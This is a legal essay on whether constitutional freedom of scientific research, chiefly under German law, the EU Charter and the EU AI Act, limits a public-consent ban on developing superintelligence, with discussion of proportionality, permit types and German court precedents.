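# Freedom of scientific research as a limit on popular vetoes over AI development

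## What would a public-consent condition require, and what does scientific freedom protect?

Scientific freedom is the legal right to choose research questions and methods, carry out research and publish the results without interference from the state, even when the government is elected and popular. Germany and Switzerland guarantee it in their constitutions, and the European Union does so in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. More than 170 states have undertaken to respect it by joining a United Nations covenant.

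Since 2025, a campaign has been asking governments to ban the building of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until the public agrees to end the ban. This is a public-consent condition, a rule that forbids an activity until a majority, or some larger share, of the public supports it. It gives the majority a popular veto, since people can stop the activity just by withholding their agreement, whether through a parliament, a referendum or opinion polls. Such a condition may conflict with scientific freedom, and the legal question is whether that right rules it out altogether or only restricts the form it can take.

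### The Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign's central document is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement's site listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected through the same petition.

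The drafters named no voting procedure or threshold, and they didn't say whether consent must come from Americans, every country with a leading AI company, or the whole world. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes executive director Anthony Aguirre complaining that no developer had asked "humanity" whether this was acceptable, and adding that the institute had. But the institute had only commissioned a poll in the United States. A statute would have to specify the procedure, the threshold and whose consent counts, even though an open letter can leave them vague.

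The two requirements also have different effects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the consensus requirement but not the buy-in requirement, under which a system that scientists agreed was safe would remain illegal for as long as the public disliked it. Most of the conflict with scientific freedom comes from that case.

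*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute and many of the same people endorsed the following March, repeats both requirements. It adds that decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life "require democratic support" rather than a decree by companies or a government. It does not describe a procedure either.

### Four forms of public consent

A legislature that wanted to turn "buy-in" into law would have at least four procedures to choose from.

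Parliament could pass a statute forbidding the development of superintelligence, then repeal it once enough members thought their voters consented to that development. This consent is indirect, and campaigners might object that a parliament can repeal a ban that most voters want to keep. But a parliament can also define its terms, write exceptions and put its reasons on record, which gives a court something to examine.

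A referendum would put the question to voters directly. A yes vote could end the ban outright, or it could let the government choose whether to lift the ban or keep it for other reasons. Voters don't have to explain their votes, so a judge reviewing the result has little evidence of their reasons beyond the text of the question and the campaign material.

Under a system based on measured support, an authority would license individual developers, and one criterion would be public approval, such as 60% in three consecutive official surveys. Published polls suggest how much the outcome could depend on the wording of the question. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's poll wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and can be controlled. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters that accompanied *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% wanted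 superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. A ban that stayed in force only while at least two thirds of the public favoured it would have lapsed under the first poll and survived under the second.

Neither question measures buy-in, because someone who wants to wait for scientific agreement may be happy to proceed once it exists. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the launch that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to count everyone outside the 5% who supported unregulated development, so it probably includes people who would accept development under strict rules.

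Finally, a parliament, a local council or the electorate could vote on each project. This procedure comes closest to having the public judge a particular piece of research. It also lets voters treat two laboratories with the same plans and safeguards differently because they prefer one owner to the other.

Whichever procedure a legislature picked, a public-consent condition would require a majority to permit a project, whereas lawmaking normally requires a majority to forbid one. Suppose 40% of the public favours a project, 30% opposes it and 30% has no opinion. A legislature reflecting those views would have trouble passing a ban, but a consent condition requiring support from half the public would keep the project illegal.

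### Why a constitutional right can bind a majority

In German law, scientific freedom covers a broad range of activities. Calliess, in *The Scope and Limits of Academic Freedom*, lists choosing research questions and methods, evaluating results, and distributing them through publications and lectures. The right belongs to anyone who independently does scientific work, including students writing a bachelor's thesis, and institutes outside the universities can invoke it against the state. A ban on a specific project or subject restricts the right and needs a justification, as does a rule that researchers must first get special permission, even from an ethics committee.

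A majority in parliament can't simply vote such a right away, because the constitution ranks above statutes. Article 1(3) of the German constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, makes this explicit by binding the legislature, the executive and the courts to the basic rights "as directly applicable law" (English translation on the site of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property). This restraint has a democratic origin, because the parliaments of more than two thirds of the participating German states ratified the Basic Law. Today's voters can change most of it through their representatives, but only with a constitutional majority, which is the larger or specially organised majority that a constitution requires for its own amendment.

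The general argument for this arrangement is that majorities shift and sometimes act in haste, so people who are likely to lose a vote need some protections that don't depend on winning it. There is an additional argument for science. According to Calliess, the German Federal Constitutional Court has repeatedly held that science does the most good for the state and the public when researchers need not answer to "societal notions of utility and political expediency". If that is why the right exists, allowing research only when the public approves seems to defeat its purpose. A defender of public consent can reply that the court's argument is about the pursuit of truth and has little to do with experiments that might kill bystanders. Both points seem right to me, and which one matters more depends on why the public withholds consent.

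The effect of such a right on a conflicting statute depends on the legal system. The German Federal Constitutional Court can declare the statute void, and any US court can refuse to apply a statute it finds unconstitutional. The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul EU legislation that violates the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects research in Article 13 (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Article 13*). The Swiss constitution (1999) guarantees freedom of research, but courts must generally apply federal statutes even when they conflict with the constitution. Under the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), states report on what they have done to honour the rights in it (Articles 16 and 17), but no international court can strike down their laws.

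The wording of the protection varies as well:

| Text | Wording on research | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| German Basic Law, Article 5(3) | "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free." | None stated for research; teachers owe allegiance to the constitution |
| EU Charter, Article 13 | "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint." | Official explanation: the limits that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows for free expression |
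| Swiss constitution, Article 20 | "Freedom of research and teaching is guaranteed." | None in the article; Article 36 sets general conditions for restricting any basic right |
| UN covenant, Article 15(3) | States undertake "to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research" | Article 4: only by law, compatibly with the nature of the right, and solely for the general welfare in a democratic society |
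| US Constitution | No clause on research | Researchers must rely on other rights, chiefly free speech under the First Amendment |

The German clause is the most striking of these because it treats research differently from neighbouring freedoms. Article 5(1) protects free expression and the press, and Article 5(2) allows general laws to limit those freedoms. Article 5(3) protects research without a limitation clause, so its text does not authorise ordinary laws to restrict it. The state can still restrict research, but only other constitutional values can justify the restriction. Calliess mentions the protection of animals, the environment and other people's fundamental rights as examples.

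### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany and in much of the rest of the world decide whether a restriction is justified by means of the proportionality test, which has four steps:

1. The restriction must have a legitimate aim.
2. It must help to achieve that aim.
3. It must be the mildest means that would be effective.
4. It must not cost more than it gains.

A restriction that fails at any step is unlawful.

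Police surveillance is a good example because Article 13(3) of the Basic Law contains most of the test. Suppose detectives want to hide a microphone in a suspect's flat. Prosecuting a crime is a legitimate aim, and a microphone can help if the suspect is probably staying there. The third step is whether something less intrusive would do, such as interviewing witnesses, and the article allows the microphone only if other methods would be "disproportionately difficult or unproductive". The last step is to weigh the loss of privacy against the gain, and here the article requires an especially serious crime, a time limit and an order from three judges. A law that allowed hidden microphones in shoplifting cases would fail at this step, even if the microphones were effective.

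The Statement's consensus requirement fits this test fairly easily. It clearly aims to protect life, and a court can ask whether a milder rule would protect life equally well. The buy-in requirement fits less easily, because public approval doesn't make a dangerous system safer, and if scientists already agree that a system is safe, danger can no longer justify the ban. Defenders could answer that people should not have to bear a grave risk they never accepted, but a majority's approval would still impose that risk on those who voted no. Defenders could also argue that democratic self-government is itself a constitutional value, and that it covers decisions about a technology capable of transforming a whole society. This defence does not depend on safety, so a court would have to decide whether self-government is weighty enough to keep harmless research illegal.

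### Entitlement licences and discretionary exemptions

A permit requirement falls between a ban and complete freedom, and German administrative lawyers distinguish two kinds of permit. One is the entitlement licence, which the authority must grant once the applicant meets the criteria in the statute. The activity is lawful in principle, and the state only checks it beforehand. Driving licences work this way, as does the approval of private schools that stand in for state schools. Under Article 7(4) of the Basic Law, approval "shall be given" when the school is not inferior in its aims, facilities and teacher training and does not encourage the segregation of pupils by their parents' means. A founder who meets these criteria can go to court and get the approval.

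A discretionary exemption is a permit that the authority may refuse even when the applicant meets the criteria, because the activity is forbidden in principle. Permission to build a house where the local plan rules out houses is typically one example. An applicant who challenges a refusal in court can usually argue only that the authority used its discretion badly, for example by ignoring a relevant fact. A researcher who needs an entitlement licence still has the right to do the research but must wait to use it, while one who needs a discretionary exemption can do the research only if the authority chooses to allow it.

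The Statement on Superintelligence is closer to the discretionary exemption. Its signatories want the prohibition "not lifted before" both requirements are met, which doesn't oblige anyone to lift it afterwards. A legislature could instead promise a licence to every developer who passes the safety tests and has the support of 60% of the public. That would formally be an entitlement licence, but while a laboratory can improve its safeguards until it passes a test, its public support may fall because of a recession or another company's scandal. An official who refuses a permit also normally has to give reasons, which the applicant can challenge in court, whereas a survey result comes without reasons.

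## Is building an advanced AI system scientific research in law?

When an authority refuses a developer permission to build superintelligence, the developer can invoke scientific freedom only if the work counts as research. If it counts as manufacturing, the developer has to rely on the rights any business has, which the state can restrict more easily.

### Two definitions of science

Germany's constitutional court defined science in 1973, after 398 academics challenged a Lower Saxony law meant to make its universities more democratic. They argued that the law violated their scientific freedom, and the court agreed in part. It held that the constitution's protection of science covers everything that, in content and form, is a serious, planned attempt to find the truth. It reasoned that scientific knowledge is never complete, so it is risky for the state to decide which approaches deserve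 protection.

This definition is broad and doesn't mention who employs the researcher, who funds the work, or whether the result turns out to be correct. In 1994 the court added that even a one-sided book with gaps in its argument can be science. A work loses protection if it isn't aimed at finding the truth and only makes a predetermined conclusion look scientific.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors the UN covenant on those rights, and its comments are influential but not binding. Its *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) takes its definition of science from UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. Under this definition, science is an organised attempt to discover causal relationships by studying phenomena objectively, and it includes "validation through sharing of findings and data and through peer review". The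 committee adds that knowledge is scientific only if it rests on critical inquiry and is open to testing and falsification.

The reference to sharing could be a problem for AI companies. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, the computing power used and how it assembled the training data, so outsiders can test the model's behaviour but can't repeat the experiment that produced it. A company could reply that UNESCO is describing science as a whole, which it attributes to "humankind", rather than setting a test that each project must pass. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a chemist's work would become science only once it was published. Still, a company that never intends to share anything has a weaker claim under the UN definition than under the German one.

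### Industrial research and product development

Private companies can invoke scientific freedom in Germany too, but it is less clear how that freedom applies to research meant to lead to a product. The closest precedent is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010), which concerned genetically modified crops. The government of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged several federal rules, including a register of the fields where such crops grew and strict liability for contaminating a neighbour's harvest.

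The court upheld the rules but assessed commercial and scientific growing under different rights. Growing crops for profit fell under freedom of occupation and the right to property. When someone grew the same crops for scientific purposes, the duty to register also slightly restricted scientific freedom. The court expressly included "development research" in that freedom and observed that releasing modified organisms is usually "a necessary step on the way to developing new products". An experiment therefore doesn't stop being research merely because the researcher hopes to sell a product later.

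In the same judgment, the court held that scientific freedom covers research even if it may endanger other people, but added that this was true at least of experimental research at universities. The court may just have been confining itself to the case it had to decide, though its wording leaves room for a later court to treat dangerous research by companies, including AI companies, differently.

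Some German scholars would narrow the right much further. One proposal would protect only the scientist's questions and ideas, not the experiments. Another would exclude research that could harm third parties. Either could leave large training runs unprotected. The objection to the first is that natural science depends on experiments. The second would make courts weigh the danger when deciding whether the right applies, although they already do so later, in the proportionality test. The constitutional court has generally taken the broad view, with an exception for people who deliberately take or damage what belongs to others. For instance, it refused to let a graffiti artist known as the "Sprayer of Zurich" rely on artistic freedom to paint other people's walls. By the same logic, freedom of research wouldn't protect a laboratory's break-in to a competitor's servers to get training data.

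The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also counts applications as science, along with the research process and the knowledge it produces, and it names industrial applications and information technology specifically. But it gives states more room to restrict applications for safety than to restrict the content of research. A company's product can therefore fall within the right to science without getting the strongest protection.

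Scientific research is a similarly broad category in EU data protection law. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (recitals are the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law) counts technological development, applied research and privately funded research as scientific research. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a formal definition, under which research may pursue a commercial interest but must also aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. A laboratory that keeps its main findings secret could have difficulty meeting the second condition.

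### Is frontier training research or manufacture?

Frontier training means training the largest and most capable models. A developer typically starts with many small experiments on the model's design and data, then uses the results to plan one very large run. That run can use tens of thousands of chips for months. Afterwards the developer trains the model further to make it useful and well behaved, then tests what it can do.

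The main argument for calling the building of an advanced AI system research is that the result is uncertain. Engineers can't tell from a training plan what a model will be able to do, so they have to build it and test it. They also compare versions that differ in one respect, as experimenters in other sciences do, and some publish their findings. The argument is especially strong for superintelligence, because nobody has built it and there is no established method to follow.

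The case for calling the building of an advanced AI system manufacture is that much of the method is already known. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If a company can forecast the result that well, the large training run begins to resemble a chemical firm's move from a test tube to an industrial vat. Most of the money goes on scale, and the company intends to sell access to the result. Uncertainty alone doesn't make the work research, just as not knowing what a well will yield doesn't make drilling for oil research.

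Some of this work may also not be "planned" in the sense of the German definition. Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2022), in *Die Regulierungsperspektive von KI/BigData in der Wissenschaft*, counts AI among the methods that scientific freedom protects, but questions whether letting AI produce chance results from data without a hypothesis deserves the same protection. A company that trained a bigger model merely to see what happened might face this objection. It could usually answer that it had a hypothesis, such as that a certain ability would improve with scale.

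On balance, the research argument is stronger for training and testing a new frontier model. A forecast of the model's loss does not show which tasks it will be able to do or whether it will behave safely, which are the things people most want to know. The manufacturing argument better fits repeat runs of an established design and serving the finished model to paying customers. A court could divide a company's work along these lines, much as the German court divided the growing of crops.

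### Four examples

The first example is a doctoral student who trains a small language model to find out whether the order of the training data affects how well it learns arithmetic. This is research under either definition, even if a company paid for the chips or the order turned out to have no effect. A ban on superintelligence shouldn't affect the student unless the legislature defined superintelligence so loosely that it covered ordinary experiments.

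The second example is a company's large training run for a model it plans to release. The company would rely on what the Federal Constitutional Court wrote about development research, and a regulator would point to that court's reservation about universities. A German court would probably accept that scientific freedom applies to the run and consider the commercial motive when weighing the restriction. It would have little reason to deny that protection, since it could still uphold the restriction. Freedom of occupation would cover selling access to the finished model.

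Suppose that an engineer at the same company publishes a paper on an algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training. Scientific freedom covers publication as well as research, whoever employs the engineer. The paper might do more than the training run to bring superintelligence closer, but a consent condition on publishing it would be harder to defend. In the United States, the argument would depend partly on whether code is speech. If the company kept the algorithm secret instead, it would rely mainly on freedom of occupation, which protects trade secrets.

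The last example is a model that a company never releases and uses only for further AI research. Because the model is a research tool, the company seems to have a better claim to scientific freedom than it would for the model meant for release. But this model may also be the most dangerous of the four, because by speeding up AI research, it could help build its own successor. The company's claim weakens if it shares none of the findings. It is also less clear who is doing the research. Spiecker genannt Döhmann notes that an algorithmic system can already take over an essential part of the scientific work, and sees no good reason to give such systems legal personality. The right would therefore belong to the people who set the questions and judge the results, and it would be hard to invoke if they had stopped doing either.

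### What a company keeps if it loses

A company that fails to show that its work is research can still rely on Article 12 of the Basic Law, which protects freedom of occupation, and Article 14, which protects property. Unlike the clause on research, both articles allow ordinary laws to limit the rights they protect.

Whether building an AI system counts as research affects which aims can justify restricting it. In the genetic engineering case, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted consumer choice and "social peace" as legitimate aims of rules on commercial growers, but it justified the burden on researchers with interests that the constitution itself protects, such as life, health, property and the environment. A legislature that wanted to calm public fears about AI could therefore cite that aim directly when restricting a manufacturer, but would have to connect the fears to a constitutional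 value when restricting a researcher.

Freedom of occupation can still be a serious obstacle. In 1958, the court struck down a rule under which Bavaria had refused to license a new pharmacy because it thought the area had enough of them. The court held that the state may bar someone from an occupation for reasons outside the applicant's control only to avert proven or highly probable serious dangers to an exceptionally important public interest. A requirement of public consent could face the same test, because consent is also outside the applicant's control. But a company barred from building superintelligence could still build other AI, so a court might treat the ban as a rule about how to practise an occupation, which needs only sufficient reasons of public interest and a proportionate burden.

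Article 12 also protects only Germans, although EU citizens get equivalent treatment. An American researcher in Munich can invoke scientific freedom like anyone else, but can defend running a business only under the weaker general freedom of action.

The right to property would protect a company's chips and data centres, but not the profit it hoped to make from them. A company relying on this right may receive compensation instead of the permission it wanted. In 2016, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law ending nuclear power but required a remedy for certain investments that the exit had made worthless.

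### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU legislature largely avoided deciding whether AI development is science. Its AI Act of 2024 applies mainly once someone puts a system or model on the market or into use, and it contains two research exemptions. *Der AI Act und die Wissenschaftsfreiheit* (Schöbel, 2025) describes one as covering research with AI and the other research on AI.

The exemption for research with AI, in Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university that builds a model to predict the properties of new materials, and uses it for nothing else, qualifies. The word "sole" makes the exemption fairly narrow. Schöbel points out that it doesn't cover a system that a university uses for both research and teaching. The scientists would also lose the exemption if they later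 founded a company and offered the model to customers.

Article 2(8), which covers research on AI, is much more useful to companies. It exempts any research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Recital 25 says the act should respect freedom of science, and extends the exemption to "product-oriented research". A company can therefore train a frontier model without first proving that it is doing science. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, and neither exemption suspends other EU law. A company that trains on personal data, for example, still has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation. Spiecker genannt Döhmann argues that giving only "research" as the purpose isn't specific enough under that regulation.

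These exemptions protect general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, less than they appear to. Once a provider puts such a model on the market, it must document how it trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must assess and reduce such risks, including those from the model's development. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, this deadline can fall before training ends, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for everything before release.

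A company that never releases its model avoids the duties for general-purpose models, which depend on putting the model on the market. A system built around such a model can still fall under the act, since "putting into service" includes a company's own use. Under Recital 25, a system not built solely for research remains subject to the act even when researchers use it. But AI research isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses, so few duties would apply. The internal research model in the fourth example would therefore escape most of the act, however capable it was.

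In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would postpone many duties for high-risk systems and allow more testing in real-world conditions. The proposal would not change the wording of either research exemption.

The exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act doesn't settle what the EU Charter protects, because a legislature can exempt more than a constitution requires and can repeal the exemption later. To require public consent for training superintelligence, the EU would have to amend Article 2(8) or pass a separate law, and a court would then have to decide whether the training was research under Article 13 of the Charter.

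### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

This differs from the AI Act, where the line depends mainly on whether a product has reached the market or gone into use. Under the convention, it also depends on what the research could do to people before then. If a laboratory tested an unreleased model by letting it try to manipulate real voters, the convention could apply even if the laboratory never planned to sell the model. It is less clear whether the convention covers merely training a dangerous model, since the exception refers to "testing or similar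 activities".

Parts of the convention still apply to exempt research. Article 13 calls on states to provide controlled environments for developing and testing AI under official supervision, and Article 25(2) directs them to exchange information about risks that arise in research. But the convention binds states and leaves them considerable choice over how to deal with private companies, so a laboratory's duties would depend on national law.

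## When may German law restrict research?

If a company persuades a German court that its training run is research, Article 5(3) of the Basic Law protects the run, but the state can still restrict research to protect another constitutional value.

### The questions a court asks

Suppose a university virologist wants to alter a bird flu virus so that it spreads between mammals, hoping to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. A health ministry forbids the experiment, and the virologist sues.

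The court first asks whether the experiment is research. Krüper and Hatun (2026) explain in *Wissenschaftsfreiheit* that judges take their standard from the scientific community, because a fixed legal definition would undermine freedom of research and researchers can't decide the question for themselves. Faked data don't count as research, but the virologist's experiment easily does.

The next question is whether the state has interfered with the right. A ban does, but withholding money usually doesn't. According to Krüper and Hatun, the right is strongest against orders about individual projects and leaves the state wide room to steer science through funding. No field of research has a constitutional right to continue. If the public dislikes virus experiments, parliament can therefore stop funding them, and virologists will have little legal ground to object. Withholding funding has much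 less effect on a company that pays for its own research.

If there is interference, the court checks whether a statute authorises it and whether that statute protects another constitutional value. A statute restricting work on the altered virus easily meets the second condition, because an escape could kill people. Finally, the court applies the proportionality test. A complete ban would probably fail if a high-security laboratory protected the public equally well, but it might survive if no laboratory was safe enough. In this weighing, the court tries to preserve as much as possible of both values, an aim German lawyers call "practical concordance".

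If the statute's only purpose were to respect the feelings of voters who find such experiments repugnant, the court would have no constitutional value to weigh against the research.

*Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* (2006) notes that German law doesn't apply the limits on one right to another, because the Basic Law formulates the limits of each right separately. A government therefore can't avoid this result by arguing that publishing is a form of expression, which general laws can limit.

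The court has had few chances to apply these rules to an outright ban. Susanne Baer, then one of its judges, reviewed its case law in a 2019 lecture. She reports in *Wer lenkt die Forschung* that, as far as she could see, no direct ban on research had come before the court. Several complaints about indirect bans, particularly decisions by medical ethics committees, had failed on procedural grounds. Any estimate of how much danger would justify a ban therefore rests largely on inference from cases about milder rules.

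### Which values count

Protecting life and health is the most important ground for restricting dangerous research. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law gives everyone the right to life and physical integrity, and the state can invoke it on behalf of laboratory staff, neighbours and anyone else an accident could reach. Other people's rights can also justify restrictions, such as a patient's right to control personal data.

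Article 1(1) calls human dignity inviolable, so a court doesn't weigh it against the expected benefits of an experiment. If researchers infected prisoners without their consent, the experiment would be unlawful even if it led to a vaccine. The harder disputes are about what dignity covers. *Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* derives significant restrictions on cloning and embryo research from Kant's rule against treating human beings merely as means. Someone who doesn't think an early embryo has human dignity could accept the rule and still reject that conclusion.

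Article 20a of the Basic Law makes the state responsible for protecting the natural foundations of life and animals, also with future generations in mind. The environment was added in 1994 and animals in 2002. Before 2002, a researcher could argue that animal protection was not a constitutional value, however much people objected to cruelty in laboratories, and so could not limit freedom of research, which has no limitation clause. The amendment removed that argument, but it did not settle how much weight animals should get, as later litigation over monkey experiments in Bremen showed. Public concern about animals became a ground for restricting research after a constitutional majority had written it into the Basic Law.

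### Why parliament has to draw the line

A restriction on research needs a good constitutional reason, and the right institution must impose it. German courts require parliament itself to make the essential decisions, especially when they affect basic rights. A ministry can fill in details, such as the thickness of a laboratory wall, but it can't decide on its own that a line of research is too dangerous to permit.

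This rule is meant to make elected members debate the restriction in public and answer for it at the next election, and to let researchers read in advance what is forbidden.

The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) has enforced the rule in favour of science. In 2013, the state of Brandenburg merged two institutions into a new university at Cottbus and Senftenberg, and the state's science ministry appointed a founding commissioner to run the university temporarily. The court found in 2015 that this arrangement violated the freedom of research and teaching because the legislature had not settled the rules itself. In 2016, as Baer recounts, the court also held that lawmakers couldn't leave the main decisions about accrediting degree courses to other bodies.

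A statute that made research conditional on public consent could run into the same problem. If it outlawed a kind of research until 60% of survey respondents approved, parliament would have set the threshold but left the decision to people who never have to give reasons or stand for election. Lawmakers could answer that they made the essential decision themselves by choosing the condition. That answer is stronger if the statute also defines the danger and the safeguards, so that the survey is only one part of parliament's scheme.

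### The 1973 university ruling

The 1973 judgment in which the court defined science was mainly about voting. In 1971, Lower Saxony replaced its professor-run universities with "group universities", where research associates, students and non-academic staff sat on the governing bodies alongside the professors. The new law gave the groups equal representation, so the others could combine to outvote the professors. The 398 academics objected to this.

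One argument on the academics' side was that freedom could suffer without any ban. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *BVerfG Urteil zur Mitbestimmung an den Hochschulen der BRD* (1973), a collection of documents from the dispute, reprints an opinion that the law professor Hans Zacher wrote for an association of university teachers about similar laws in other states. Zacher feared slow processes, such as giving way to pressure and avoiding conflict, more than open attacks on a professor's opinions. He thought a law that failed to guard against these processes violated the constitution, because a researcher can hardly sue over them one at a time.

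The judgment of 29 May 1973 gave each side part of what it wanted. The group university was constitutional, and nothing in Article 5(3) entitled professors to the traditional arrangement. But the state had to organise its universities in a way that kept independent scientific work possible, and for bodies whose decisions directly affect research or teaching, this had consequences for the distribution of votes:

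| Decisions about | What the professors as a group must have |
|---|---|
| Teaching | A decisive influence, for which half the votes is enough |
| Research and the appointment of professors | A further influence that lets them prevail |

On a council with twenty votes, ten would let the professors block any proposal on teaching but not pass their own. For research they would need eleven, or an equivalent such as a casting vote. The translation in German History in Documents and Images' *The Struggle for Codetermination and the Group University (May 29, 1973)* has "more than half" for teaching too, but the German text requires only half. The difference between teaching and research now matters much less because, as Geis (2023) points out in *Konstante im Wandel*, professors in practice need a majority on university bodies for both.

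The court also ruled out giving non-academic staff an undifferentiated say on research and teaching. The legislature had to consider what each group could contribute to a decision and how much the decision affected it, even if a laboratory technician knew a great deal about an experiment.

Two of the eight judges, Helmut Simon and Wiltraut Rupp-von Brünneck, dissented. They objected that the majority had derived detailed voting rules from a short sentence that contains none, and had put the court in the legislature's place. They thought Lower Saxony could give professors a majority but didn't have to. The education workers' union complained more bluntly that the court had turned the freedom of science into a right to rule. Meinel (2017), in *Das erste Hochschulurteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom Mai 1973*, counts the judgment among the most disputed in the court's history.

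The ruling helps with the question of popular vetoes, but only indirectly. The court stopped a democratic reform from letting people outside a discipline outvote those within it on research. But the outsiders were members of the same university, not the electorate, and the case concerned how public institutions are run. A professor who loses a vote about laboratory space has a different complaint from a company that parliament forbids to build something dangerous.

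### The duty to think about consequences

Five years later, the court had to decide whether the state could make scientists consider what others might do with their findings. Under Hesse's universities act, everyone involved in research and teaching had to consider the social consequences of scientific knowledge. Anyone who learned of results that irresponsible people could use to seriously endanger health, life or peaceful coexistence was also supposed to inform the faculty council or a central university body.

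The academics who challenged the act had reason to worry, because "social consequences" could mean nearly anything, including an economics paper's effect on the government's popularity. A duty to report colleagues' results might also lead researchers to avoid controversial subjects.

In its ruling of 1 March 1978, the court upheld both duties but read them narrowly. Scientists had to consider serious consequences for constitutionally protected interests, but did not have to adopt any particular political view of what is good for society. They also had to inform the university of dangers, but this duty did not itself allow anyone to stop the research. The court explained that conflicts between science and other constitutional values must be resolved by interpreting the constitution as a whole, and that science does not automatically take priority.

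The court's remark about science and political expediency, which Calliess cites, also comes from this judgment. So the court saw no contradiction between keeping politics out of science and making scientists report dangerous results. A similar law for AI might require a laboratory to tell an authority when a model shows a dangerous ability. It would be much easier to defend than a ban, because the laboratory could go on working.

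### The duty to protect

The constitution can require restrictions as well as permit them. Under the "duty to protect", the state must guard life and health against dangers that private persons create.

The court derived this duty from Articles 2(2) and 1(1) together in its first abortion ruling, in 1975, which held that the state must protect life against other private persons. Article 2(2) doesn't state the duty explicitly. Basic rights are primarily rights against the state, so the right to life first of all forbids officials to kill people. But Article 1(1) requires the state to protect human dignity as well as respect it. The court has since applied the duty to technical hazards such as aircraft noise and nuclear power stations.

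A law on dangerous research therefore has to respect the constitutional rights of both researchers, who can complain that it restricts them too much, and the people exposed to the danger, who can complain that it protects them too little. The state's duty to protect also benefits scientists. Krüper and Hatun note that the state must shield research and teaching from disruption by third parties. Police who ignored activists smashing up a laboratory would breach that duty.

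Neighbours of a laboratory seldom win such cases. Parliament has wide discretion over how to protect people, and the court normally intervenes only if the state has done nothing or has chosen measures that are plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate. One complainant asked it to make the German government act against experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because they might create black holes that would destroy the Earth. In February 2010 the court refused to take up the case. However large the feared disaster, the complainant still had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause it, and general distrust of established physics wasn't enough. People who wanted a court to halt AI development could probably give a more coherent account, since many AI researchers share their fear, but they would also have to show that the existing rules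 were completely inadequate.

### The Kalkar reactor

The leading case on uncertain technological risk concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces more plutonium than it consumes, and plutonium can be used in bombs. The authorities granted the first construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have it revoked.

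The appeal court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought the Atomic Energy Act was too vague for a technology with consequences as great as those of fast breeder reactors. It feared accidents, and also that a plutonium economy would need so much security that civil liberties would suffer. It believed parliament had to decide specifically about these reactors, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

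The decision of 8 August 1978, translated in part in *Kalkar Case 1* (Kommers 1997), upheld the licence law. The judges agreed that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy at all, because that choice deeply affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. But parliament had already made the choice by passing the act, which also covered fast breeders. It didn't have to declare separately that it accepted their risks.

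The act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court found this precise enough and compared it with two weaker standards. A law that refers to generally recognised technical rules lets a judge ask what most practitioners think, but it lags behind new developments. A law that refers to the state of the art keeps up better, but the facts are harder to establish. The act's standard is stricter still, because the required precautions grow with what scientists learn. A fixed list of safety measures could become outdated and leave people less safe. This reasoning is useful to anyone drafting a law on AI because it means parliament can settle the essentials without predicting every technical detail.

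The court held that even after every known precaution, some risk of an accident may remain, but it must be less likely the worse its consequences would be. Demanding certainty, it reasoned, would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out approving almost any technology. Risks had to be judged by practical reason, and everyone had to bear any uncertainty that practical reason could not exclude as a burden of living in society. The farm owner therefore had no personal veto. This weakens the argument that people should never have to bear a grave risk they haven't accepted, because German constitutional law lets parliament accept some risks on their behalf.

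The court also said that only the future would show whether breeder technology was useful or harmful, and that judges had no legal criteria for deciding such a question better than politicians could. Parliament and the government were therefore responsible for the decision. They also had to make every effort to recognise dangers in time, and parliament might have to reconsider its policy if new developments called it into question.

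The Kalkar reactor was finished in 1985 but never went into operation, because the state government withheld the operating permit. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

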